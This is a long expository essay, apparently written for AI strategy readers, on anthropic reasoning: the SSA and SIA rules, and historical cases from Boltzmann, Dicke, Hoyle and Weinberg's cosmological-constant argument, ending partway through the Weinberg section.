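# The track record of anthropic arguments and how much weight AI strategy should give them

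## What is an anthropic argument, and how could its record be judged?

An anthropic argument draws a conclusion about the world from the fact that observers exist, or from an observer's own place among them. Cosmologists have used such arguments to explain the values of physical constants, and others have used them to estimate how rare intelligent life is or how long humanity will last. The name comes from the Greek word for a human being and is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic. People now apply arguments of the same form to advanced AI, for instance to claim that we probably live in a computer simulation, but there we have almost no way to check them against experience. The older arguments in cosmology and biology have been around for decades, long enough for some to be tested, so it makes sense to look at their record first.

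### From fishing nets to observers

The basic idea is the ordinary one that the way data are collected can bias them. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) takes its opening example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If small fish slip through the net, no catch, however large, can settle the question. A similar bias misled the *Literary Digest* in 1936, when it forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. It had drawn its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, but many poor voters, who favoured Roosevelt, had neither a telephone nor a car.

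An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind in which the "net" is the existence of an observer, because some outcomes leave no one to observe them. For example, intelligent life arose on Earth, but this does not show that it arises on most planets like Earth, because anyone who asks the question must live on, or descend from, a planet where it did arise. As long as intelligent life appears somewhere, the observation is equally probable whether it arises on one such planet in a trillion or on half of them. More data of the same sort would not help. Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent species in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligence evolved on its home planet. They would all answer yes, however easily intelligence evolves, so the surveyor would learn nothing about how easily it does.

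The physicist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. Under his weak anthropic principle, we must remember that our location in the universe is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being ..." Under the strong version, the universe as a whole must allow for observers at some stage. Carter later regretted the name, because the principle applies to any observers, human or not. Other writers added their own principles, and Bostrom counted more than thirty, many of them unrelated to selection effects.

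Critics have dismissed the weak principle as a tautology, and it nearly is one. Bostrom quotes a good reply from the philosopher John Leslie. It is also a tautology that three fours make twelve, yet this helps explain why nobody should walk into a wood that three groups of four lions have entered and only eleven lions have left. The arithmetic explains this only when combined with facts about the lions. Similarly, the weak principle explains something only when combined with a further claim about the world, which can be wrong. The principle also gives no method for allowing for our position as observers, though it requires us to do so.

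### Two rules for counting observers

The usual method for weighing evidence is Bayes' theorem. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. The posterior is the probability after the evidence, and in terms of odds the calculation is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

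In the earlier pond example, suppose the prior odds are even between "no small fish" and "half the fish are small". If the net catches only large fish, a catch of a hundred fish is certain to be all large on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. If the net takes fish at random, the same catch has a chance of less than one in 10³⁰ on the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis is almost certainly false.

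It is less obvious what the evidence is when observers are involved. Suppose the universe is so large that almost any observation occurs somewhere in it, because instruments fail or, in Bostrom's more extreme case, because a deluded brain forms by chance out of a thermal fluctuation. One theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at 2.7 kelvin, and a rival puts it at 3.1. Astronomers measure 2.7. If the evidence is only that somebody measures 2.7, both theories make it practically certain, so the measurement doesn't help us decide between them. If the evidence is that *we* measure 2.7, it favors the first theory, provided we may assume that we are probably not among the rare deluded observers. That assumption needs a rule to justify it, and philosophers have two main candidates.

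An example shows how they differ. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one observer, in room 1, and if it lands tails, it creates ten, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. The rooms look identical from inside. You wake up in one of them, knowing all this. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a set called your reference class. Here that set is everyone the machine creates. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, all of these observers find themselves in a room like yours, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

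The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Tails produces ten times as many of these observers as heads, so the even prior odds become 10 to 1 in favour of tails, and the probability of heads falls to 1/11.

*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, states both rules in general form. For each possible world, let *n* be the number of observers in it whose evidence matches yours, and let *r* be the number of observers in it who belong to your reference class. Under SIA you multiply each world's prior probability by *n*, and under SSA you multiply it by *n*/*r*. Under both rules you then rescale the results to add up to one.

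Now let the lights come on, so that you can see you are in room 1. On heads this was certain, and on tails it had one chance in ten. Under SSA heads therefore rises from 1/2 to 10/11. Under SIA it rises from 1/11 to 1/2. Each rule keeps the coin at even odds at one stage and departs from them at the other, and if tails creates a million people instead of ten, the departure becomes near-certainty. Much of the philosophical dispute is about which departure is easier to live with. (The jump to 10/11 under SSA is also the engine of the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that there will not be very many humans after us.)

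There is a mathematical reason why nobody has found a rule that behaves well at both stages. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, set up such problems within the standard axioms of probability and stated four reasonable-looking conditions. The first is a technicality about events of probability zero. The second is that an observer who knows only which rooms are occupied should think each of them equally likely to be hers. The third is that if an outsider telephones room 1 and gets an answer, the two people should agree about the coin, because they have exactly the same information. The fourth is that an observer's overall credence should match the objective chance, given that anyone exists at all. Barlow proved that no assignment of probabilities meets all four when the number of observers depends on chance. In the coin case, the outsider knew that room 1 would be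 occupied either way, so she learns nothing from the call and stays at 1/2. The occupant must then also be at 1/2, which is the SIA answer for someone who knows she is in room 1. This conflicts with the fourth condition, which requires her to be at 1/2 *before* she knows her room, as SSA says.

### What is wrong with each rule

SSA depends on the reference class, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. Carlsmith varies the coin case so that heads creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle, while tails creates ten humans in white rooms. You wake as a human in a white room. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you had only a one in ten chance of being the human on heads, so SSA gives heads 1/11. If they do not belong, it gives 1/2. It seems strange for a belief about a coin to depend on whether you "could have been" a chimpanzee. Bostrom, who developed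 SSA, readily excludes rocks but admits that Neanderthals, people who could not follow the argument, and superintelligent computers are hard cases.

Using the narrowest class, observers with exactly your evidence, does not work either. Suppose the machine always creates ten people, and gives a red jacket to one of them on heads and to all ten on tails. Finding that your jacket is red clearly favours tails. But everyone in the narrowest class has a red jacket on both hypotheses, so seeing yours would not change your belief. In a large universe, the same class would make the measured temperature of the microwave background irrelevant to our beliefs about its true temperature.

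Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, about which reasonable people may also differ. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, expresses no belief about the world and so should not influence anyone's conclusions about matters of fact.

SIA escapes this problem. In Bostrom's version, which combines the two rules, you multiply the prior by the size of the class and then by the fraction of the class that shares your data, so the size cancels. But SIA faces another objection, which Bostrom calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two equally well-supported candidates. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. The physicists are about to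 run a simple experiment to test them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more probable. If the experiment then favours the first theory, the philosopher can blame a faulty instrument, because the chance of a fault is far greater than one in a trillion. Bostrom took the case as a strong reason to reject SIA, and added that the rule would make us certain, by reasoning alone, that the universe is infinite.

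Carlsmith grants that the philosopher's conclusion is a bad result, but replies that we should be open to accepting it because SSA leads to results at least as presumptuous, and some that are worse. Suppose we know that Earth sits at the centre of a finite universe, and two theories disagree about how many observers live further out. We know we are not those distant observers, so SIA favours neither theory and we can wait for the experiment. Under SSA, a large population elsewhere makes it surprising that we are here, so the philosopher bets heavily on the theory with fewer observers.

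SSA's implications look worse if the machine creates the observer in room 1 before the coin is tossed. The calculation does not change, so she should be 10/11 confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Carlsmith gives a more absurd example, in which a boulder is rolling towards a puppy and the only person in existence resolves to create a trillion more people unless the boulder swerves. If SSA is right, and the new people would belong to her reference class, she should now expect the boulder to swerve.

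This comparison works better against SSA than in favour of SIA. Carlsmith concedes that SIA makes an infinite universe certain and then fails when used to compare one infinite universe with another, because *n* is infinite in both. He also advises against being sure of either rule and would welcome a third that improved on both.

Neal proposes a method, full non-indexical conditioning, that needs neither a reference class nor a special rule about existence. You take into account everything you know, including all your memories, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". You leave out the information that this someone is *you*, which philosophers call indexical. In the original coin case, suppose each observer also flips a second coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. The chance that somebody gets that sequence is 0.125 with one observer (heads) and about 0.74 with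 ten (tails), a likelihood ratio of almost 6 for tails. With twenty flips instead of three, any particular sequence is so rare that the ratio is practically 10. A lifetime of memories is rarer still, so the probability of heads comes out at 1/11, as under SIA.

Neal separates two cases of the Presumptuous Philosopher. If the theories differ in how densely observers fill a universe of the same size, he accepts the philosopher's reasoning. If they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the thought experiment is too extreme to support any conclusion. His approach is weakest when a universe is large enough to contain several people with exactly your memories, because "someone with these memories exists" is then close to certain on every theory and can't help decide between them. Neal therefore considers only universes where such duplicates are unlikely. Carlsmith, following the philosophers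 Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, finds that restriction unjustified, and it does leave out the very large universes that many anthropic arguments are about.

### Three uses of the same idea

The dispute over rules matters more for some arguments than for others, depending on what the argument is for.

The most modest use of an anthropic argument is to correct for bias in data. We use the selection effect to identify what the evidence cannot show, as with the fish, or with the fact that life arose on Earth. Such a correction usually removes a conclusion without replacing it, and it rests on facts that we can check independently. Even hostile critics accept this use. Smolin (2018), in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, calls the anthropic principle unscientific but says he does not object to selection effects of this sort.

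A more ambitious use is to explain a value that physicists have already measured. Several constants of nature seem to lie in the narrow ranges that permit stars and chemistry. If there is a multiverse, a large ensemble of regions or universes in which the constants may differ, then observers will find themselves only in the parts where they can exist, and our own constants need no further explanation. This argument depends on both the weak principle and the existence of a multiverse, which nobody has observed.

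The boldest use of an anthropic argument is to predict a value before anyone knows it. Besides positing a multiverse, the theorist has to say how often each value occurs in it and how many observers go with each value. The theorist must also assume typicality, meaning that what we observe is what a randomly chosen observer would probably observe. This assumption is SSA or something close to it, and it has the same trouble with reference classes.

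### Four tests of a prediction

We can judge corrections as ordinary statistics. Predictions need stricter treatment, because a striking success would support the multiverse and the assumption that we are typical observers, as well as the predicted number. Four tests seem fair.

The prediction must predate the measurement. A theorist who already knows the answer can adjust the ensemble, the definition of an observer or the range of acceptable values until the theory fits, often without noticing. A publication date is the simplest protection against this. Explanations of known values fail this test and earn less credit, although they may still be correct, and under Bayes' theorem a theory can gain support from facts that were already known.

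The prediction must also be narrow enough that it could fail. Suppose a rival theory spreads its probability evenly over a range. If the anthropic argument confines the value to a tenth of that range, a correct prediction gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If it allows nine tenths, the ratio is only 1.1, which should change almost no one's mind. Smolin doubts that multiverse arguments can fail at all. He points out that a sufficiently varied ensemble will have some member with any property we discover in our universe, and that if the theory already implies that our universe is rare, even an improbable finding does not count against it. Defenders can answer with Bostrom's treatment of the microwave background, on which a theory does badly when it makes our observation rare *among observers*, even if it guarantees that the observation occurs somewhere. This answer is good only for someone who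 accepts typicality and can say how the observers are distributed.

Judging the record also requires checking whether each argument needed observers. Physicists sometimes present a result as anthropic when it follows just as well from a plain fact, such as the existence of carbon or galaxies. This can be checked by deleting every mention of life and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the result should be credited to ordinary inference. Smolin claims that the two best-known successes, by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the physicist Steven Weinberg, did not need observers.

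Finally, the prediction should hold under reasonable changes of assumption. Smolin objects that a small, sensible change in the ensemble of which we are supposed to be typical can turn a true conclusion into a false one. Bostrom is far more sympathetic to anthropic arguments, but he agrees that this matters and calls insensitivity to the reference class "one hallmark of scientific objectivity." He ranks the arguments by this standard. He considers the conclusion that we are not deluded brains produced by a thermal fluctuation very solid, because it holds for almost any reference class. Estimates of how many improbable steps intelligent life required need somewhat stronger assumptions. The doomsday argument needs a class that includes our remote descendants, however different from us they are, and he thinks a reasonable person can decline to use such a class.

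The choice between SSA and SIA is one of the assumptions to vary. It may make little difference in cosmology. Barlow found in a worked example that the two rules give nearly the same answers when there are many observers and many independent components, and he notes that models of the multiverse typically meet those conditions. His result gives no reason to expect similar agreement in an argument about a single civilisation and its future.

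## Were the early successes really anthropic?

People regularly cite three arguments as early successes or forerunners of the anthropic principle, though all three are older than the term. Boltzmann used one to explain why the universe has not run down, Dicke used another to explain a numerical coincidence, and Hoyle, according to popular accounts, used a third to discover a property of the carbon nucleus. None of them successfully predicted anything from the existence of observers, though Dicke's argument works well as a correction.

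### Boltzmann's fluctuation

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of a closed system does not fall. Ludwig Boltzmann explained this law as a matter of probability. Air molecules can spread through a room in vastly more ways than they can crowd into one corner, so random motion nearly always leads towards disorder. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of ways the molecules can be arranged. The probability of a chance drop in entropy of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so each further unit makes the drop about 2.7 times rarer.

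If the universe has existed forever, it should have reached a uniform equilibrium long ago, yet we see hot stars in cold space. In 1895 Boltzmann published an explanation he credited to his old assistant, Dr Schuetz, that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium but is so large that a region like ours will occasionally become ordered by chance. He soon added that living beings would find themselves in such a region. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls this arguably the first application of the anthropic principle in modern science. Ćirković notes in *Anthropic Fluctuations vs. Weak Anthropic Principle* that this was not Boltzmann's preferred explanation. Boltzmann listed first the possibility that the universe began in a very improbable, low-entropy state, which is close to what cosmologists now believe.

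The fluctuation hypothesis fails because its own formula makes small fluctuations far more common than large ones. Eddington pointed out in 1931 that observers do not need a whole galaxy, so if we live in a fluctuation, we should expect it to be about the smallest that could contain us. A fluctuation that lowers entropy by 100 units is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times more common than one that lowers it by 200, and the real reductions are far larger. A lone solar system surrounded by uniform gas should therefore be overwhelmingly more common than an ordered galaxy. Observers may not even need a solar system. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended the reasoning to a "Boltzmann brain", a single brain that forms by chance, perhaps with a full set of false memories, and soon dissolves.

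Richard Feynman told his first-year students that if the order we see came from a fluctuation, then whenever we look at a part of the world we have never seen before, we should find it mixed up. Astronomers have since looked at billions of light years of previously unseen space and found stars and galaxies everywhere.

A defender of the fluctuation hypothesis could reply that a small fluctuation might also produce a false memory of having looked. Ćirković traces this point to the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who argued in 1939 that a fluctuation that produces false evidence of an ordered past is far more probable than one that contains such a past. But this reply further weakens the hypothesis, because anyone who accepts it must distrust the observations and calculations that led them to the hypothesis. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning that it cannot be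 both true and justifiably believed.

Boltzmann was explaining a fact that everyone already knew, so he earns no credit for foresight. His hypothesis did make a risky prediction, that the world should contain little more order than observers require, but this turned out to be false. The hypothesis also depended on observers, because without them there is no reason to expect to be in an ordered region rather than in the lifeless rest of the universe. Changing the definition of an observer hardly helps. Ćirković objects that nobody knows how large a fluctuation life requires, and that conditions on the largest scales may be necessary for it. That is fair, but the hypothesis survives only if life on Earth requires practically all the order in the observable universe. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) concludes that the actual entropy is much lower than our existence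 requires.

The failure supports Bostrom's view that we can test an ensemble by working out which observations would be rare among its observers. Even Smolin allows such a test when nearly all the universes with life share a property that we could look for and fail to find.

Cosmologists now use the same reasoning against some modern theories. If the energy of empty space stays constant, the universe may last practically forever at a tiny but non-zero temperature, and random fluctuations could produce brains. Carroll estimates the rate at about e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that the choice of units makes no difference. But in a universe that lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds, that rate still produces about e^(10¹²²) brains, compared with at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. Carroll argues that we should reject any theory that implies this outcome, but that a positive cosmological constant alone does not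 guarantee it.

This is still disputed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that cosmological models should not be judged by how many Boltzmann brains they predict, because observers with a suitable inductive prior will treat themselves as ordinary even if they know the universe is full of such brains. If that is right, cosmologists lose a way to rule out theories, but Boltzmann's hypothesis still gives no reason to expect order to extend as far as we can see.

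### Dirac's coincidence and Dicke's answer

In *The Cosmological Constants* (1937), Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, pointed out that two enormous numbers are about equal. The electric force between an electron and a proton is about 10³⁹ times stronger than the gravitational force between them. The age of the universe, which astronomers then put at two billion years, is also about 10³⁹ when measured in a natural atomic unit of time, roughly the time light takes to cross an electron as classical physics pictures it. Dirac did not believe this was an accident, and he proposed that very large numbers of this kind are always tied to the age of the universe.

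The age of the universe, *t*, keeps growing, so the ratio of the forces would have to grow with it. If the electric force stays fixed, the strength of gravity must fall in proportion to 1/*t*. In a universe about 14 billion years old, gravity would weaken by roughly 7 parts in 10¹¹ every year.

Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, found the gap in this reasoning and set out his answer in papers between 1957 and 1961. Dirac had treated the present as a random moment in cosmic history. But someone has to be alive to measure the age of the universe, and Dicke argued that this is possible only during a certain period. It cannot be too early, because stars must first make carbon and scatter it into space. (As he put it, "carbon is required to make physicists.") It cannot be too late either, because the stars burn out. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, gives the estimate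 of a star's lifetime that Dicke used:

*T*(star) ≈ (ħ/*Mc*²) × (ħ*c*/*GM*²)

Here *M* is the mass of the proton, *G* the gravitational constant, *c* the speed of light and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. The first bracket is a tiny unit of time from atomic physics. The second is a pure number, about 2 × 10³⁸, which is large because gravity is weak. A star's lifetime in atomic units is therefore about equal to this number. If observers exist only while stars burn, the age they measure for the universe will be of the same order as a star's lifetime, and Dirac's coincidence follows without any change in *G*.

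The two numbers match only loosely, since the age of the universe in Dicke's units is about 10⁴², roughly five thousand times the other number. Still, the gap could have been many more powers of ten if nothing had constrained the age.

Dirac replied that habitable planets could exist only for a limited time under Dicke's assumption, but could exist forever under his own. He saw no decisive argument either way and said he preferred the assumption that allowed endless life.

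Measurements have ruled out gravity weakening at the rate Dirac predicted. If gravity weakened, the planets and the Moon would drift outwards and take longer to orbit. Physicists can check this by timing radio signals to spacecraft on Mars, or laser pulses that bounce off reflectors on the Moon. *Fundamental constants* (2024) cites a 1983 analysis, based largely on the Viking landers on Mars, that put the yearly change in *G* at (2 ± 4) parts in 10¹², which was already enough to exclude Dirac's rate. The lunar result in *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) is (−5.0 ± 9.6) parts in 10¹⁵, which is consistent with no change and thousands of times smaller than Dirac needed.

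Dicke did not predict a constant *G*, so this should not count as a successful anthropic prediction. Kragh reports that in 1958 Dicke did not see his argument as a clear alternative to varying constants, and that he and his student Carl Brans later developed a theory in which gravity weakens more slowly than Dirac had proposed. Dicke's argument removed a reason to expect *G* to change but gave no reason to expect it to stay constant. Carter later wrote that physicists could in principle have used conventional physics to predict such coincidences before anyone observed them, which may be true, although nobody did.

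The argument is very good as a correction for bias. It depends on facts about stars that astronomers can check independently, and it works for any observers who need heavy elements and starlight, so the choice between SSA and SIA hardly matters. Even Smolin accepts it as logically sound. We can work out that the two large numbers should roughly agree just from the fact that stars like the Sun are now burning. We need observers only to explain why we should not be surprised to find ourselves at such a time, which is the point Dirac overlooked.

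### Hoyle's carbon level

The third case has the best claim to be a real prediction. Stars fuse hydrogen into helium, but building anything heavier is difficult because no nucleus with five or eight particles is stable. In 1952 the physicist Edwin Salpeter published a way round the obstacle. In the hot core of a red giant star, three helium nuclei, also called alpha particles, can combine in two steps:

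helium-4 + helium-4 ⇌ beryllium-8

beryllium-8 + helium-4 → carbon-12 + gamma rays

Beryllium-8 decays almost immediately, and at any moment there is only about one beryllium-8 nucleus for every ten billion helium nuclei. That is just enough for some to capture a third alpha particle before they decay.

Hoyle took up the problem while visiting the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in early 1953. Salpeter's figures implied that carbon would capture helium and turn into oxygen faster than the star could replace it. Shaviv (2015), in *Who Discovered the Hoyle Level?*, describes Hoyle's method as reverse engineering. Hoyle started from the observed amounts of carbon and oxygen and worked out how fast the carbon reaction had to run.

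The speed he needed could come from a resonance. A nucleus can have only certain amounts of energy, and fusion goes much faster when the energy of the colliding particles matches one of these levels. Beryllium-8 and helium-4 together have about 7.37 million electronvolts (MeV) more energy than carbon-12 in its lowest state. Hoyle concluded that carbon-12 must have a level about 0.31 MeV above that, at 7.68 MeV. This would raise the yield of carbon to about ten million times Salpeter's figure. Oxygen-16 has a level that would speed up the destruction of carbon if it were slightly higher. Physicists already knew of that level, so it was not part of the prediction.

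A Caltech group under Ward Whaling looked for the carbon level by firing heavy hydrogen nuclei at nitrogen-14, which produces carbon-12 and an alpha particle. When the carbon is left in an excited state, the alpha particle comes out slower. The group found a level at 7.68 ± 0.03 MeV, which later experiments refined to 7.653 ± 0.008 MeV.

The success was slightly less surprising than the usual story suggests. Experimenters had reported a level at 7.62 MeV in 1940, a more precise experiment in 1951 failed to find it, and a 1952 compilation from the same Caltech laboratory showed one at 7.5. Shaviv says that Whaling's group "rediscovered" the level. Hoyle also announced nothing publicly until after the experiment, so our knowledge of the order of events depends partly on the participants' memories. But their accounts agree that he came to the laboratory asking for the measurement, and he gave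 a definite figure when the existing evidence was contradictory. This seems to have been a narrow prediction made in advance.

The historian Helge Kragh found no evidence, in *When is a prediction anthropic?*, that Hoyle or his colleagues connected the level with life in 1953. Hoyle made no such connection in his papers on the prediction, or in a 1957 lecture on science and religion, even though he discussed there whether the laws of nuclear physics were designed to promote life. Kragh found the first such link in a book Hoyle published in 1965.

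The astrophysicists Bernard Carr and Martin Rees brought the carbon level into the anthropic literature in 1979, in an influential survey of anthropic arguments, but they did not count it as an anthropic prediction. They concluded that the principle was "entirely post hoc" and had not yet predicted any feature of the universe. The familiar story spread only in the 1980s. In a popular 1989 book, Rees and John Gribbin had Hoyle saying "in effect" that carbon must have the level because we exist, and Kragh points out that they invented the quotation. Other scientists cited the two short 1953 papers eight times between 1953 and 1981, and 62 times from 1982 to 2009. Hoyle himself came to describe his prediction as an early use of the weak anthropic principle about forty years after making it.

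### Does the premise about life do any work?

Kragh's history settles what Hoyle was thinking, but a defender could say that his motives are irrelevant and that the argument is anthropic whatever he had in mind. Smolin's objection is aimed at the argument itself. He sets it out in four steps:

1. Life needs plenty of carbon.
2. The universe does contain plenty of carbon.
3. By the known laws of physics, stars could have made it only if carbon-12 has a certain level.
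4. So carbon-12 has that level.

If you delete the first step, the conclusion still follows. Smolin also argues that if the experiment had found nothing, Hoyle would have checked his calculations or looked for another source of carbon, such as collisions between neutron stars. He would not have doubted that life needs carbon. Replacing the first step with the claim that we live in a life-permitting member of a multiverse doesn't help either, because the conclusion still follows from the observed carbon alone.

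A defender can answer that our existence is evidence too. Someone who had never studied the stars could look at their own body and infer that the universe makes carbon. This is valid, but it gives a much vaguer prediction. *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life* (2025) reports that, in stars that start with few heavy elements, the level could move by about 0.3 MeV in either direction before carbon or oxygen production became the limiting factor. If life can tolerate roughly that range, Hoyle could have inferred from the existence of life only that the level was somewhere between about 7.35 and 7.95 MeV. He got to 7.68 MeV by using the measured proportions of the elements, so he did not need the premise about life.

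The best reply is to give up defending the prediction and ask instead why the forces of nature put the level where stars can make both carbon and oxygen. Observing carbon doesn't explain that. A selection effect can if the forces vary from region to region, as Hoyle speculated in a 1975 textbook, because observers like us would arise only where the level is in a suitable place. Smolin's four steps don't undermine this explanation, which depends on the premise about life.

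The more special the level's position is, the more there is to explain, and calculations have given different impressions of how special it is. Mario Livio and colleagues found in 1989 that raising the level by 0.06 MeV would still leave carbon and oxygen in line with the observed amounts, which they thought weakened the anthropic case. Weinberg likewise judged that the level was "not such a close call after all". Heinz Oberhummer's group instead varied the strength of the nuclear force, and concluded that a change of about 0.5 per cent would make carbon-based life impossible. These results are compatible, because a small change in the force can shift the level a long way, but how fine-tuned the level appears depends on which quantity one varies.

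Even the strongest version of this reply depends on a multiverse and explains a number that physicists had already measured. Weinberg later tried to use the existence of observers to predict the cosmological constant, which nobody had yet measured.

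## Did Weinberg predict the cosmological constant?

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that if the energy of empty space varies across a multiverse, observers should find it to be small but probably not zero. Most physicists expected exactly zero. Eleven years later astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and a small, positive cosmological constant is the simplest explanation. This is the best-known success of anthropic reasoning, and Weinberg deserves credit for it. But the most secure part of his argument does not depend on observers, and the part that does fits the data worse in one recent calculation than in his own.

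### Why the value is a puzzle

The cosmological constant, written Λ, is the energy density of empty space in Einstein's equations. Quantum theory suggests it should be enormous, because fields fluctuate even in a vacuum and these fluctuations carry energy. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, noted that fluctuations of the gravitational field alone should contribute about 120 orders of magnitude more than observations allow. Other contributions, which nobody can calculate, may cancel this one, but the cancellation would have to be accurate to 120 decimal places.

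The figure of 120 assumes that current theories hold almost up to the Planck scale, an energy far beyond the reach of any experiment. A more cautious estimate uses only known particles. In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) explain that a particle of mass *M* should contribute a density of order *M*⁴, and that the observed density corresponds to an energy of about a thousandth of an electronvolt. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, has a mass of about 170 billion electronvolts, so its contribution is still too large by a factor of roughly 10⁵⁷.

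Faced with this, physicists mostly assumed that some undiscovered principle made the constant zero. Garriga and Vilenkin (1999) recalled in *On likely values of the cosmological constant* that this belief was almost universal until the discovery of cosmic acceleration, which came as "a total surprise". The discovery also created a second puzzle. The density of matter falls as space expands, while the energy density of empty space stays the same, so their ratio changes enormously over cosmic history. Yet we happen to live when the two are within a factor of three of each other.

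Weinberg compared the search for a principle that fixes Λ to Johannes Kepler's attempt to derive the sizes of the planets' orbits from nested geometrical solids. Those sizes turned out to be accidents of history. We can still explain why Earth lies at a distance from the Sun where water is liquid, because there are many planets and we could only have arisen on a suitable one. Weinberg thought Λ could be explained in the same way, but only if there have been very many big bangs with different values of Λ.

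### The limit set by galaxies

Weinberg's 1987 argument begins with the fact that expansion dilutes matter but not vacuum energy, the energy of empty space. If every distance doubles, the same matter fills eight times the volume, so its density falls to an eighth. Matter therefore dominates at first, but any positive vacuum energy eventually overtakes it. Astronomers describe the amount of expansion by the redshift *z*. Light from a galaxy at redshift *z* left when distances were smaller by a factor of 1 + *z* and matter was (1 + *z*)³ times denser than it is today.

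Galaxies grow from patches of the early universe that were slightly denser than their surroundings. The extra gravity slows a patch's expansion until the patch stops expanding and collapses. Positive vacuum energy counteracts this by speeding up the expansion. Once vacuum energy dominates, a patch that has not begun to collapse never will, although galaxies that already exist hold together. So a universe can contain galaxies only if its vacuum energy density is roughly no greater than the density of matter when the first galaxies formed.

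To get a formula, start about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the microwave background began its journey, and take a patch that is denser than average by a small fraction δ. While matter dominates, this excess grows in proportion to the size of the universe. It therefore reaches about 1, and the patch collapses, once distances have grown by a factor of about 1/δ. By then the average density of matter has fallen to about δ³ of its starting value, and the vacuum energy must lie below that level. Weinberg treated the patch as a sphere, which gives the exact coefficient:

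ρ(vacuum) < (500/729) × ρ(start) × δ³

In 1987 nobody had yet measured δ, but astronomers could see distant galaxies. If the earliest ones formed at redshift *z*, the same spherical model gives a limit in terms of today's matter density:

ρ(vacuum) < (π²/3) × (1 + *z*)³ × ρ(matter today)

*Cosmology and Gravitation* (2015) confirms that Weinberg used a redshift of 4.5, which allows a vacuum energy up to about 550 times today's matter density. He later quoted a limit of about 200, using a redshift of 5 and the rougher condition that the vacuum energy should not exceed the matter density at that redshift. Negative values are also limited, because negative vacuum energy makes a universe collapse, possibly before life can evolve. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* gives Weinberg's full range as −1 to 550.

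The measured value is about 2.3, so the upper limit was correct, but it was more than two hundred times the measured value, which is too high to count as an estimate. The argument also doesn't depend on life, because it still works with every mention of life deleted. We see galaxies, and under the known laws of physics they could not have formed if Λ were larger than this limit, so Λ is not larger than this limit. Smolin makes this objection, as he did to Hoyle's carbon level.

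### From a limit to a likely value

Weinberg wanted more than a limit. He suggested in 1987 that since a value far above the limit would leave no observers, and there was no obvious reason for it to be far below, we should expect it to be roughly comparable to the limit. This step does need a multiverse and observers. Alexander Vilenkin later called the underlying assumption the "principle of mediocrity", which is another name for typicality. The calculation has the form

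chance of observing a value ∝ how common the value is in the multiverse × number of observers who find it

Nobody knows either factor directly, but in a January 1997 preprint, *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg explained how to estimate both.

For the first factor they used a flat prior, which treats equal intervals of Λ as equally common. The range of Λ that permits galaxies is tiny compared with the energies of particle physics, and a smooth distribution looks flat over a small enough range. The argument fails if the distribution rises sharply or vanishes at zero, but they knew of nothing in fundamental physics that made zero special. They compared this to the temperature of Antarctic ice, whose distribution has to end at absolute zero and at the melting point. Nobody would expect anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit, an arbitrary point in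 between.

For the second factor, Martel and colleagues assumed that the number of astronomers is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. The choice between SSA and SIA does not matter at this stage, because all the regions exist if the multiverse theory is true, so there is only one population from which to draw an observer. Deciding who belongs in that population is harder, and the number of observers may be infinite. Martel and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had not thought through the infinite case, and proposed counting astronomers per fixed amount of matter.

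George Efstathiou made a detailed calculation of this kind in 1995. He estimated how many galaxies would form at each value of Λ and counted only observers who measure the same microwave background temperature as we do. He concluded that anthropic selection might explain a value close to the one astronomers now accept. Martel and colleagues reported that his calculation contained errors and replaced it with a simpler model of collapsing spheres that they could solve on paper.

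They found that 90 per cent of observers should measure a value between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average. Few should measure large values, because these suppress galaxy formation. Few should measure values very near zero either, because these make up a tiny part of the permitted range. A measurement can therefore distinguish this theory from one that predicts exactly zero.

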